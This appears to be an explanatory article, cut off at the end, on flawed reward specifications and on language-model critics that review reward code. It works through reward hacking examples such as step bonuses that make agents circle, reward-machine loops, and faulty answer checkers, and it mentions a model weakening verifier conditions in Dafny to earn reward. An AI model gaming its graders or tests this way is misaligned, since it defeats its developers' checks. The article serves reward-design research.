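# How well language models find and fix flawed reward specifications, and what happens when they miss

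## What is a reward specification, and in what ways can it be flawed?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a program scores what it did, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward. Engineers have long used this method for robots and computer games, and they now also use it to train large language models in mathematics and programming. The quality of the reward limits how well training can go, and rewards are easy to get wrong. Some developers therefore ask a language model to read the scoring code, the tests or the instructions, report faults and suggest repairs. The usefulness of this check depends on which faults are present and how hard they are to detect.

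### States, actions and returns

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard formulation. At each step, the environment is in some state, such as a robot's position in a building. The system picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the system receives a number, the reward for that step. The system picks actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to each action in every state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, which may be success, failure or a time limit.

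Training aims at the highest expected return, which is the sum of an episode's rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away counts for about 0.37. At γ = 1, a reward counts the same no matter when it arrives.

This definition does not include the designer's purpose. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that artificial agents cannot perceive reward in the world, so someone has to program it. In their running example, a robot must bring coffee to an office without stepping on the decorations. The program gives a reward of 1 when the robot arrives with the coffee, and it ends the episode with no reward if a decoration breaks. If the programmer forgets the second rule and the shortest route crosses a decoration, the best policy under any discounting of future reward is to take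 that route and break the decoration. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone that is rewarded for covering users with a signal, so it hovers near them while its battery runs dangerously low.

The flaw can be outside the scoring code. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases in which the score rewards the wrong thing from cases in which the score is reasonable but the environment has a bug or a missing constraint that lets the agent skip the challenge. The boundary is fuzzy because the score and the environment together define the task. "Reward specification" therefore covers the task description, the environment, and the grader, which examines an attempt and returns the score.

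### Four kinds of grader, and how they err

In a simulator, the grader is usually a few lines of hand-written code. MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds used in research, has a typical one. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) uses a version that gives an agent 1 − 0.9 × (steps/324) for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The agent receives 0.94 if it arrives at step 20 and 0.1 if it arrives at step 324, the last step allowed.

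For a language model that writes software, the grader runs the program against a set of tests. For mathematics, it extracts the final answer and compares it with a known one. When a program can't grade the attempt, as with an essay, developers write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have another model score the attempt against it. Alternatively, they train a reward model, a network that learns from human preferences to predict which of several outputs people would favour.

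All of these are proxies for the goal, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) describes them. Answer checkers usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the answer, and no finite set of tests covers everything a program might do.

A grader can make two kinds of error when it scores an attempt. A false accept rewards a wrong answer, and a false reject denies reward to a right one. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, gives the example of a mathematics checker that accepts the first number it finds anywhere in the response. If the right answer is 12, a solution that mentions 12 in passing and concludes 15 gets full marks. A checker that accepts only "0.5" and rejects "1/2" produces a false reject. The false accept rate is the share of wrong attempts that earn reward, and the false reject rate is the share of right attempts that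 do not. What counts as wrong depends partly on what the grader is meant to reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that if the aim is valid reasoning, rewarding a correct answer reached through faulty steps is a false accept.

The same work gives a simple model of how grader mistakes weaken training. Many training methods compare each attempt with the average for a group of attempts at the same question. If the grader's mistakes depend only on whether the attempt is right, the useful signal is multiplied by 1 − (false accept rate) − (false reject rate). With rates of 20% and 10%, the signal still pushes the policy in the right direction, at 70% strength. Real mistakes seldom depend only on whether the attempt is right. A weak test suite, as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) stresses, accepts the same wrong program every time, so a policy can learn to write it.

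### Misspecified and inefficient rewards

A misspecified reward is one whose highest-scoring behaviour differs from what its designers wanted. Reward hacking occurs when a policy exploits such a reward to get a high score without doing the intended task. Some definitions of misspecification are broader. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true order of preference among outputs. Almost every practical reward is misspecified by that definition, because ranking a single pair of outputs in the wrong order is enough. The narrower definition depends only on the highest-scoring behaviour, which is what training pushes the policy towards.

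An inefficient reward ranks the right behaviour highest but gives too little guidance for the policy to learn it in reasonable time. In DoorKey-8×8, a MiniGrid task, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal, but it is rewarded only for reaching the goal. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents trained on this reward alone succeeded 2.3% of the time after 3,000 episodes. With human-designed bonuses for the intermediate stages, agents succeeded every time. The original reward was correct, but agents wandering at random almost never reached the goal. One measure of this problem is the "reward horizon", the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) takes from earlier work by Laud and DeJong.

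More frequent reward does not always help. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that training can stay near answers of middling quality for an arbitrarily long time, even when every answer receives the correct reward. This happens when the policy starts out much more likely to produce the middling answer than the best one. Partial credit can then slow learning, and a grader that scores the middling answer lower than it deserves can speed learning up. So one cannot judge how efficient a reward is without knowing something about the policy that will train on it.

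Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards to guide learning towards a distant goal. It is the usual remedy for inefficient learning, but also a common way to turn a sound reward into a misspecified one.

### A step bonus, worked by hand

Suppose an agent has to walk to a goal 20 steps away. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which lasts at most 100 steps. The designer worries that the agent will stand around and never find the goal, so they add a reward of 0.02 for every forward step. For simplicity, assume that every action is a forward step and that rewards are not discounted.

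An agent that walks straight to the goal earns 20 × 0.02 + 1 = 1.4, while one that walks in circles until time runs out earns 100 × 0.02 = 2.0. An agent that already circles would earn 0.6 less by switching to the direct route, so training keeps it circling.

The best policy is to wander for 99 steps and step onto the goal with the hundredth, which earns 3.0, more than circling does. With a bonus below 0.0125 per step, the direct route beats circling, but for any bonus above zero the best policy still arrives as late as it can, because each extra step adds a little reward. Discounting does not fix the design either, since at γ = 0.99 circling is worth about 1.27 and the direct route about 1.19.

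The figure of 0.02 comes from a bonus of this kind that a language model wrote for DoorKey-8×8. Wang and colleagues watched the agent walk in circles and succeed about 5% of the time. Randløv and Alstrøm made the same mistake in 1998, when they trained a simulated bicycle rider with a reward for driving towards the goal and no penalty for driving away from it. The rider went round the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to a passage quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016).

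### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

A year later Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add guidance without this risk. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might express how near the state is to the goal. For a move from s to s′ the agent then receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

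Moving up in potential pays, and moving back down costs. At γ = 1 the payments along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Only the first and last potentials remain, and in a closed loop they belong to the same state, so they cancel too and the loop earns nothing.

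In the example, let Φ be −0.02 times the number of steps left to the goal, which makes it −0.4 at the start and 0 at the goal. An agent that walks round a small square might be 20, 19, 18, 19 and then 20 steps from the goal. It gains 0.02 twice and loses 0.02 twice, for a total of 0. The flat step bonus would have given it 0.08 for the same lap. The bicycle's reward, which had a bonus for approaching the goal but no penalty for moving away, would have given it 0.04.

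If a time limit stops a circling agent five steps short of the goal, its shaping rewards sum to −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3, and an agent stopped elsewhere would get a different amount. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) showed that this final potential can change the best policy. In his counterexample, one exit has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, while another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, the agent gets 1000 for entering the worthless exit and 110 for entering the good one. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, including at a time limit. Every episode in the walking example then gets the same 0.4 from shaping, whatever route the agent takes.

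| Behaviour | Total with the step bonus | Total with potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal in 20 steps | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Circles until step 100 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Wanders, then reaches the goal at step 100 | 3.0 | 1.4 |

Ng and colleagues also prove that, without more knowledge of the environment, one can't rule out that an added reward without the potential form will change which policy is best. Bahrpeyma explains that no other form is safe in every environment, but some are safe in particular ones. For someone reviewing reward code, a bonus without the potential form is therefore a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove there is a flaw.

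The guarantee also doesn't cover learning speed. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a badly chosen potential can slow learning without limit. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared potentials on a grid with a strip of deadly lava and a single gap in it. Agents learned faster than with no shaping when the potential followed the shortest walkable path, but no better than with no shaping when it followed the straight-line distance, which ignores the lava. The straight-line potential was negative everywhere except at an ending, and death counts as an ending, so a step into the lava halfway along gave a reward of about 0.5, against 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. These rewards even out over a whole episode, and dying is never the best policy, but early in training these agents died in the lava more than twice as often. In 20 runs with a bonus that rewarded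 moving closer to the goal without penalizing moving away, no agent learned the task.

Nor does the theorem repair the reward underneath. If the original reward is misspecified, potential-based shaping faithfully preserves the wrong optimum.

### Critics, and flaws that raise no error

A critic is a language model that a developer asks to judge a reward specification. (In reinforcement learning, the word also has an older, different meaning, which is the part of some algorithms that estimates future reward.) A critic can miss, by approving a flawed specification, or raise a false alarm, by reporting a flaw in a sound one. Both are errors about the whole specification, whereas false accepts and false rejects are a grader's errors on single attempts. A critic that reports a flaw in every specification never misses, so its miss rate means little without its false-alarm rate. False alarms can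 also do harm if someone acts on them. Wang and colleagues suspect that an automatic detector in their system triggered needless rewrites that made usable rewards worse.

A critic has to detect flaws and repair them, and it can succeed at the first but fail at the second. In the step bonus example, a critic may correctly see that circling earns more reward than finishing, and propose cutting the bonus from 0.02 to 0.01. The direct route would then earn 1.2 and circling 1.0, but finishing at step 100 would earn 2.0, so the agent would still get more reward by dawdling. Deleting the bonus would remove the misspecification but bring back the slow learning that the bonus was meant to fix.

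Ordinary software testing catches few of these flaws. In Wang and colleagues' system, each generated reward function first had to pass a check for syntax errors and crashes on dummy inputs. A step bonus passes this check because it is valid code that returns a valid number, and the computer has no record of the designer's intention to compare it with.

Training does not reveal a misspecified reward either, because the score rises as it would in healthy training. Ray gives an example in which a simple search program tried out templates for answers to arithmetic problems, kept those that a faulty checker rewarded, and varied them. By the last round the average reward was 0.967, but a stricter checker that was not used in the search judged 15.4% of the answers correct. When the search used the strict checker as its reward, reward and correctness both ended at 0.762. Anyone who saw only the two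 reward figures would have thought the run with the faulty checker was better. An inefficient reward is easier to notice because the score stays flat, although a flat score can have many other causes.

A silently accepted flaw is one that passes review without an error or a warning, so training goes ahead with it. Ray uses a similar phrase, "silent false positive", for a single wrong attempt that the grader accepts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises developers to log the real measure of success separately from the reward. For the walking agent, they can count the episodes that end at the goal. But when a program's reward comes from a test suite that is also the only measure of its correctness, they have no separate measure to log until somebody writes better tests.

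## Can a language model find the flaw by reading the reward code?

A language model critic that works from text alone needs the least compute, because nobody has to train a policy first. A developer gives it the task description, the reward code and a list of the variables the code can use, then asks whether the reward fits the task. The critic can compare the code with a written statement of what the designer wanted, but it is given no examples of behaviour, so it has to predict how a policy will respond to the reward.

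### Two early critics

*Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 in several roles to write rewards for agents playing Minecraft. As designer, the model wrote a Python function and explained its reasoning in comments at the top. As critic, it looked for syntax errors and checked whether the code matched the comments, followed the rules for reward functions and took account of information about the game, such as the names of blocks. If the critic objected, the designer revised the code and resubmitted it, for up to three reviews. In the published pseudocode, training then starts with the latest draft, even if the critic has rejected every draft it saw.

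The main test was a search for diamond ore underground, where lava often kills the agent. Li and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each one added. One of these parts, the "trajectory analyzer", uses GPT-4 to read records of failed attempts and suggest changes.

| Parts in use | Success | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | 35.1% | 58.2% |
| Designer and critic | 40.5% | 49.3% |
| Designer and analyzer | 43.1% | 47.8% |
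| Designer, critic and analyzer | 45.2% | 45.2% |

The agent had already learned from recorded play, and it succeeded 38.9% of the time before this training. The designer's unreviewed reward therefore made the agent worse, and the critic's review turned that loss into a small gain. The review added 5.4 percentage points without the analyzer but only 2.1 with it. Li and colleagues give a single figure for each combination, so the 2.1 points could be due to chance.

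The paper's example is a penalty that refers to "magma" when the game's name for the block is "lava". The code runs, but the penalty never applies. A critic that has the list of block names can spot the mismatch by reading the code.

Other flaws showed up only in the records of play. One reward function rewarded the agent for moving, so the agent went back and forth. A later version penalized lava in the field of view, so the agent looked up or down to keep the lava out of sight and stopped exploring properly. In both cases the code may well have matched the designer's reasoning, which had overlooked an easy way to get the reward. Li and colleagues had fixed the rewards at 1 for final outcomes and 0.1 for intermediate progress so that the model didn't have to tune them, but eleven intermediate rewards still add up to more than the reward for one success.

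A year later, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement*, gave the critic less to read at once. Their system, ERFSL, designs rewards for mobile agents that collect data, with a separate component for each requirement, such as avoiding collisions or saving energy. When a summary of the training log indicates that a component fails its requirement, the critic lists possible reasons, rereads the environment code and the requirement, and writes a corrected version. Xie and colleagues report that one round of correction was enough for every component, both with GPT-4o and with the smaller GPT-4o mini.

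They also planted an error by changing a minus sign to a plus, which turned the collision penalty into a reward, and the critic found it. Their baseline was modelled on Eureka, a system in which a language model rewrites a whole reward function after seeing training results. The baseline only adjusted the weights of the components, even when told in the prompt that the code contained errors.

This is a single planted error, and it is easy to spot because a plus sign in a collision penalty contradicts the penalty's purpose within one line. The critic also had the component on its own, next to the requirement, while the baseline had the entire function. The result could come from the narrower view, the step-by-step prompt, or both. Xie and colleagues also asked the critic why the code failed, which presumes a fault. They did not test it on sound components, so the rate at which it would wrongly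 "correct" those is unknown.

A critic that finds only one error in four would pass a one-error test a quarter of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a critic finds at least nine errors in ten, a tester would have to plant 29 errors and the critic would have to find them all, because a critic with a true rate of 90% would find all 29 with probability 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. The tester would also need to include sound components.

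### Rewards written as machines

A fault can hide almost anywhere in free-form Python. In 2018, Toro Icarte, Klassen and two colleagues proposed a more restricted format, the reward machine. It suits tasks in which the right reward depends on what has already happened, such as rewarding an agent for opening a door only after it has found the key.

A reward machine is a small diagram of stages that runs alongside the environment. It has these parts:

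- a finite set of states, each standing for a stage of the task, with one marked as the start and one or more marked as final;
- a set of events, such as "the agent holds a key";
- a labelling function, which examines the environment after every action and reports which event has occurred;
- a transition function, which gives the next machine state for each state and event;
- a reward function, which gives the payment for each move.

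Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, had a language model write all of these from a description of the task. For the DoorKey task from the previous section, the model wrote this machine:

| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0 (start) | Agent holds a key | u1 | 0.2 |
| u1 | Door is open | u2 | 0.3 |
| u1 | Agent no longer holds a key | u0 | −0.2 |
| u2 | Agent stands on the goal | u3 (final) | 1.0 |

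Any other event leaves the machine in its current state and gives no reward. The labelling function consists of a few short Python functions. The one for the first event returns "true" if the agent is carrying an object of type "key".

An agent that completes the task collects 0.2 + 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.5 from the machine, on top of the game's own reward for reaching the goal. Opening and closing the door repeatedly earns nothing more, because no transition leads back from u2. An agent that picks up the key and drops it again gains 0.2 and then loses 0.2. Because the loss comes a step later, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces it to 0.198, so each lap earns 0.002. Repeating the lap forever earns a discounted total of about 0.1, half of what the agent gets for picking up the key and keeping it.

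The policy also receives a numerical encoding of a short description of the current machine state, which indicates the stage the agent has reached. Agents trained this way solved DoorKey and three harder MiniGrid tasks on which an ordinary learning algorithm made no progress. These results show that the machines were useful, but not how much the critic contributed to them.

### The critic in ARM-FM

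The system alternates between a generator and a critic for a set number of rounds. The critic's prompt is a detailed checklist for checking whether every relevant change in the environment has a transition, whether setbacks carry penalties, whether the reward sizes allow reward hacking, and whether the machine has unreachable states or unintended loops. The critic must cite specific transitions and end with a verdict that either approves the machine or demands changes. A second generator and critic do the same for the labelling code. A person can replace the critic in any round, and the generator then receives that person's comment along with the history of earlier attempts.

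Creus Castanyer and colleagues did not measure the critic's effect. Their additional experiments cover other exploration methods, longer training and a reward based on matching images to text, but none tests the method without the critic. They report that a human check found the DoorKey machine correct after three rounds, but they don't give the first draft's result, so we can't tell whether the critic improved it.

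The paper's record of human help is more informative. People gave feedback in three of the seven environments listed. In one MiniGrid task, the machine had no transition for an agent that drops the key. In another, the rewards were too sparse, and a person suggested rewarding progress such as crossing doors. In Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the agent would grasp an object without moving it to its destination, and a person changed the sizes of the rewards. The paper does not report whether the critic had already approved these drafts, so it is unclear whether the critic missed the faults. All three are kinds of fault that the critic's checklist covers.

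Open models of various sizes wrote machines, without human correction, for 1,000 tasks from XLand-MiniGrid, a generator of small grid-world tasks. Another language model, Qwen3-30B, judged whether each machine and its labelling code were correct. Larger models did better, and Qwen3-32B was among the strongest. Mistral-Small was better at the structure of machines than at the code that detects events.

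The judge also works by reading text, and the paper doesn't compare its verdicts with human labels or with the results of running the code. It wrote none of the machines it graded, but it belongs to the same family as Qwen3-32B and may make some of the same mistakes. The multi-task training experiment used only ten of the 1,000 tasks. The scores are reasonable evidence that larger models write machines that another model judges correct, but they don't establish how many of those machines would train an agent to do the task.

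### A loop that got through

*ARM-FM* includes a guarantee that training on a machine's rewards leaves the best policy for the original task unchanged. The guarantee assumes that no loop in the machine has a positive total reward and that the final reward is larger than anything an agent can collect without finishing. Creus Castanyer and colleagues say that all the machines in their experiments meet the condition on loops.

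The Meta-World machine, as printed, does not. It pays 0.20 when the robot's gripper comes near the object and another 0.40 when the gripper grasps it. Letting go costs 0.40 and sends the machine back to the start, where being near the object pays 0.20 again. Each lap of approaching, grasping and releasing therefore earns

0.20 + 0.40 − 0.40 = 0.20.

Ignoring discounting, 15 laps earn a reward of 3.0, more than the 2.9 for going through every stage to success once. An agent can also run some laps before finishing, like the one in the previous section that wandered before stepping onto the goal. Despite the loop, agents with this machine did better on most of the tasks than agents with only a reward for success. The person who rescaled the rewards may have introduced the loop, but the published machine still contains a fault that is explicitly listed on the critic's checklist.

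The guarantee's two assumptions are also not enough. Suppose that one route always reaches the goal, while another passes a checkpoint worth 0.5 and then reaches the goal eight times in ten. With a final reward of 1, the safe route earns 1 and the risky one earns 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 on average. There is no loop, and the final reward is larger than the checkpoint's, yet the policy that earns the most reward fails one time in five. If the game's own reward of 1 for success is added, the risky route still earns more, 2.1 against 2. The form of shaping that Ng and colleagues proved safe would subtract the 0.5 when the episode ends.

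Finally, the argument assumes that the machine's final state means success in the original task and that the labelling code detects events correctly, both of which a critic is supposed to check.

### What a program can check

Creus Castanyer and colleagues suggest that formal verification, which uses a program to prove that a system has a stated property, might one day reduce or remove the need for a human reviewer. Reward machines suit this method because they are finite graphs, and the largest one printed in *ARM-FM* has six states.

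A simple search can check whether any path leads from the start to a final state, and whether the agent can enter a state from which it can't reach success. Some dead ends are deliberate, such as a failure state for breaking a decoration, so the designer has to mark those. Standard shortest-path algorithms can find loops with a positive total reward. A program can also test for the potential-based form by trying to assign each state a number so that every move's reward equals the difference between the numbers of the two states it connects. This is impossible in the Meta-World machine, which has a separate transition for grasping the object without first coming near it. The grasping state would need a value of 0.60 for an agent that comes near the object first and 0.40 for one that grasps it directly.

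Even a simple consistency check would have caught errors in the machine printed for Craftium, a Minecraft-like game. The machine declares four states but has a transition to a fifth. It also lists the rewards for stone, iron and diamond on transitions that don't exist, so running it as printed would reward the agent only for wood. Agents trained with a Craftium machine learned the whole sequence, so the printed version may differ from the one the researchers ran.

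None of these checks tests whether the goal is right. Suppose a model misreads the DoorKey task and makes u2, where the door is open, the final state. Every state is reachable, there are no dead ends and no loop earns reward, so the machine passes, but the agent learns to open the door and stop. The checks also miss transitions that are impossible in the game. If a transition required the agent to hold a key and a ball at once, the graph would still show a path to success, even though a MiniGrid agent can carry only one object.

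A verifier can check a richer property, such as "the agent never reaches the goal before the door opens", if somebody writes it as a logical formula. But the formula may also be wrong. If the same language model writes both the formula and the machine from the same misreading, the verifier will miss the mistake because the machine will satisfy the formula.

Formal proofs of ordinary programs have a related weakness. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. A model can get a program through the verifier by weakening the conditions it has to satisfy. The reward function therefore compares those conditions with the originals and gives no reward if they have changed. This keeps the model from earning reward by weakening the conditions, but it doesn't fix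 conditions that were too weak from the start.

### Verifiers and language models in 2026

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes a loop similar to the one *ARM-FM* suggests. A language model writes a specification and a small model of the environment, a verifier checks one against the other and returns counterexamples, and the language model revises its work. This check would catch the impossible transition with the key and the ball if the model of the environment is accurate. Delgrange's paper sets out a research agenda and does not test the loop.

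Researchers have tried similar loops on related problems. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026), a language model writes scoring functions that guide a planning program. When one fails, a checker returns the exact state where it failed, with the scores of that state and the states that follow it. *Designing FSMs Specifications from Requirements with GPT 4.0* (2026) compares state machines written by a language model with a known correct machine and gives the model a list of the wrong transitions. Among faulty machines with ten states, seven were correct after one round of this feedback, one after two and one after three. Both kinds of feedback are more precise than a language model's opinion, but the second requires knowing the right answer in advance, and someone designing a new reward doesn't have it.

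A known answer is still useful for measuring how well language models write reward machines. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) had the open model Gemma-4-31B write reward machines for 12 tasks, ten times each, and compared them with machines written by experts. For most tasks, a program checked whether both machines accepted the same minimal event sequences of up to 15 steps. This is much more reliable than having another model judge the machines.

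When the model had the experts' list of events and wrote a separate machine for each independent part of a task, all 120 results matched. When it wrote one machine for the whole task, 87 matched, and it failed every time on three tasks whose parts the agent could do in more than one order. When it also had to invent the events but still wrote separate machines, 114 matched. The other six were malformed, for example because the same event led to two different states. A program can detect malformed machines without comparing them to an expert's.

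These results are encouraging for short, clear instructions such as "Open both the drawer and the window." They provide little evidence about how well a model sets the sizes of rewards, because the prompt fixed the reward at 0 for intermediate steps and 1 for success, with a penalty of 1 for undoing a finished task. The model therefore had no chance to repeat the Meta-World mistake.

A correct reward machine can still receive wrong events. Parac and colleagues used the same model to detect events in images, and it correctly judged whether a window was fully open in 59% of frames. Answering "no" every time would have been correct in 64%. On a task that involved closing and locking the drawer and window, agents trained with an expert's machine and the model's labels succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 97% with true labels. A different learning algorithm reached 92% with the model's labels,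 so the damage from a faulty labelling function depends on how the agent learns as well as how often the labels are wrong.

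## Does evidence from a trial training run help the critic?

A developer can train a policy on a reward for a while and give the critic the results, rather than asking it to predict how a policy will respond. The critic then revises the reward code, and the process repeats. Each round requires a training run, but the run can reveal behaviour that nobody foresaw.

### Eureka and CARD

Most later systems start from the loop in *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 receives a task description and the environment's source code, and writes 16 reward functions. The system trains a policy on each one and scores the policy with a fitness function, a human-written measure of success at the task. GPT-4 then receives the best reward function and a summary of its training, and writes 16 variations. Each search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, for a total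 of up to 400 training runs.

The summary lists the value of each reward component at several points in training, next to the fitness score, so it can show that a penalty stayed flat while another term grew. When Ma and colleagues gave the model only the fitness score, the average result on nine robot tasks fell by 28.6%. With the full summary, the model's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. Researchers still use the loop as a baseline. For example, *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) describes a small version with GPT-6 Astra, limited to two rounds of two candidates.

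Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, reduced the computation the loop needs. Their system, CARD, writes one reward function at a time and revises it twice. It used about 14,000 tokens (units of text a model reads and writes) per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka. CARD also skips some of the training. It keeps successful and failed episodes from earlier runs and calculates the reward each would have received under the revised function. If too few of the successful episodes score higher than the failed ones, CARD sends this result to the model without training a policy.

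Successful episodes tend to end early, which leaves less time to collect reward, so CARD compares the average reward per step. This lets some flaws through. For example, with a bonus of 0.02 per step, the walking agent earns 1.4 in 20 steps on the direct route (0.07 per step) and 2.0 in 100 steps by circling (0.02 per step). The reward passes the check because the direct route has the higher average, but the agent is trained to maximize the total and would learn to circle. CARD then trains a policy, and the low success rate exposes the problem. The check saves some training runs, but a reward that passes it still has to be tested by training a policy.

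### When the model also writes the yardstick

Both systems rely on people to define success, and the definition may be incomplete. Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic summary with a person's written comments while teaching a simulated humanoid to run. The resulting gait was slightly slower than the one from the automatic search, but safer and more stable, and a large majority of 20 users preferred it. A measure of forward progress cannot capture those advantages. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) points out that designing a fitness measure can be as hard as designing the reward.

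Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) also let the model define success in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. Their system, LEARN-Opt, starts from a written description of the robot and the goal. The model reasons about what good behaviour would look like, proposes a way to measure it, and writes code that computes this measure from recorded episodes and ranks the candidate reward functions. The system repeats this process to produce three "analyzers", which vote on the best of eight candidates in each round.

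Cardenoso and Caarls ran ten searches on each of five robot tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1 nano. The best of the ten results matched or beat Eureka's best on most tasks, but the average result was worse than the simulator's default reward. They picked the best of the ten using measures they had written themselves. A user without such measures would have to rely on the analyzers to make that choice too.

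Human measures also made the search itself more consistent. On a task where a four-legged robot has to run forward, the average speed was 6.27 (standard deviation 2.40) when LEARN-Opt used its own measures and 8.12 (standard deviation 0.42) when Cardenoso and Caarls supplied theirs. The default reward gave 7.04.

The larger danger is that the reward and the measure of success share one misunderstanding, as a reward machine and the formula for checking it can. That robot was told to "run forward as fast as possible". If the model takes this to mean speed in any direction, a robot running in circles gets top scores on both. Voting helps when the analyzers make unrelated errors, but not when one model misreads the same description three times.

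Cardenoso and Caarls tested their analyzers on 150 sets of results, checking how often their vote picked the candidate that the human measure ranked first. Agreement rose with the number of analyzers, up to about three, and fell when each analyzer used more measurements. The goals were speed and an open drawer, which are hard to misunderstand, so the test provides little evidence about vaguer tasks.

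### Diagnosing a failed reward

Wang and colleagues kept a fixed definition of success, which is whether the agent completed the task, and asked whether diagnoses from a trial run help the model repair its reward. Their loop works as follows:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a reward function from a description of the task.
2. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trains an agent on it for 500 episodes.
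3. If the agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, the loop stops.
4. Otherwise, a program applies fixed diagnostic rules to the results. The model receives its own code, the success rate, the average reward, any warnings and a standing list of common mistakes, and rewrites the function.
5. After at most three rewrites, a new agent trains from scratch for 3,000 episodes on the latest version.

The rules are simple thresholds.

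| Warning | Condition |
|---|---|
| Possible reward hacking | Average reward above 0.5, success below 20% |
| Shaping too weak | Average reward below 0.1, success below 10% |
| Plateau | Success has stalled after more than 1,000 episodes |

The plateau rule can't trigger in a 500-episode trial. An agent with an average reward of 0.3 and a success rate of 5% triggers neither of the other two rules, even though its reward clearly isn't working.

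Wang and colleagues sorted the faults in the generated functions into three types. In *reward flooding*, rewards given at every step outweigh the reward for finishing, as the step bonus did. This can make the reward function misspecified. In a *misread interface*, the code misuses the environment, for instance by treating the number for "turn left" as a direction of travel. No rule detects this fault directly, so the model has to infer it from poor results. In *weak shaping*, which was rarer, the bonuses are too small to guide the agent, which leaves the reward function inefficient.

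In one run of the loop on DoorKey-8×8, the task with the key, the door and the goal, the first reward function gave one-off bonuses for picking up the key and opening the door. It also gave 0.01 for every step spent holding the key before the door was open, so an agent that carried the key for 100 steps would collect 1.0, the game's maximum reward for reaching the goal. The agent in the first trial succeeded 29% of the time. The model then removed the per-step reward and made other changes, and the next two trials reached 67% and 78%. Full training on the final version reached 99%, although that agent also trained for six times as many episodes as the trial agents.

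Wang and colleagues credit the improvement partly to new code that tracks how far the agent has got in each room. In the function they print, that code records the agent's furthest position but gives no reward for it, so it cannot have guided the agent. A rising success rate is good evidence that a new reward works better, but much weaker evidence that the stated reason for the change is right.

### Results across tasks

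Wang and colleagues ran each condition with ten random seeds, and the model wrote a separate reward function for each seed. The table gives average success rates in percent, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Task | No shaping | One attempt | After refinement | Human-designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 ± 1.1 | 58.3 ± 47.3 | 97.6 ± 3.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 ± 5.3 | 31.2 ± 37.1 | 86.7 ± 28.5 | 29.2 ± 17.8 |
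| UnlockPickup | 0.1 ± 0.3 | 15.8 ± 7.8 | 24.3 ± 10.3 | 18.9 ± 5.2 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 ± 23.7 | 38.2 ± 19.3 | 54.4 ± 13.7 | 63.1 ± 15.6 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 ± 4.2 | 19.9 ± 6.5 | 23.3 ± 7.2 | 17.7 ± 2.9 |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5 ± 0.7 | 7.4 ± 5.0 | 6.6 ± 2.3 | 6.5 ± 3.1 |

On two further tasks, BlockedUnlockPickup and MultiRoom-N6, no method got above 1%. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did better on average without reward shaping than with the refined reward.

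The spread of 47.3 points on DoorKey-8×8 means that a first attempt usually either worked almost perfectly or failed almost completely. To find out why, Wang and colleagues trained agents on every combination of five reward functions and five training seeds. They attribute 96% of the variation (uncertainty range 66% to 100%) to the reward function. The seed mattered very little, so a better reward function could make a large difference.

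Refinement also uses more training, up to 4,500 episodes instead of 3,000. This does not explain the gain on DoorKey-8×8, where agents given 4,500 episodes reached 4.7% without shaping and 57.9% with a first-attempt reward. On KeyCorridor, the extra episodes raised the first-attempt result to 54.8%, so longer training might explain some of the improvement there.

### What produced the gain?

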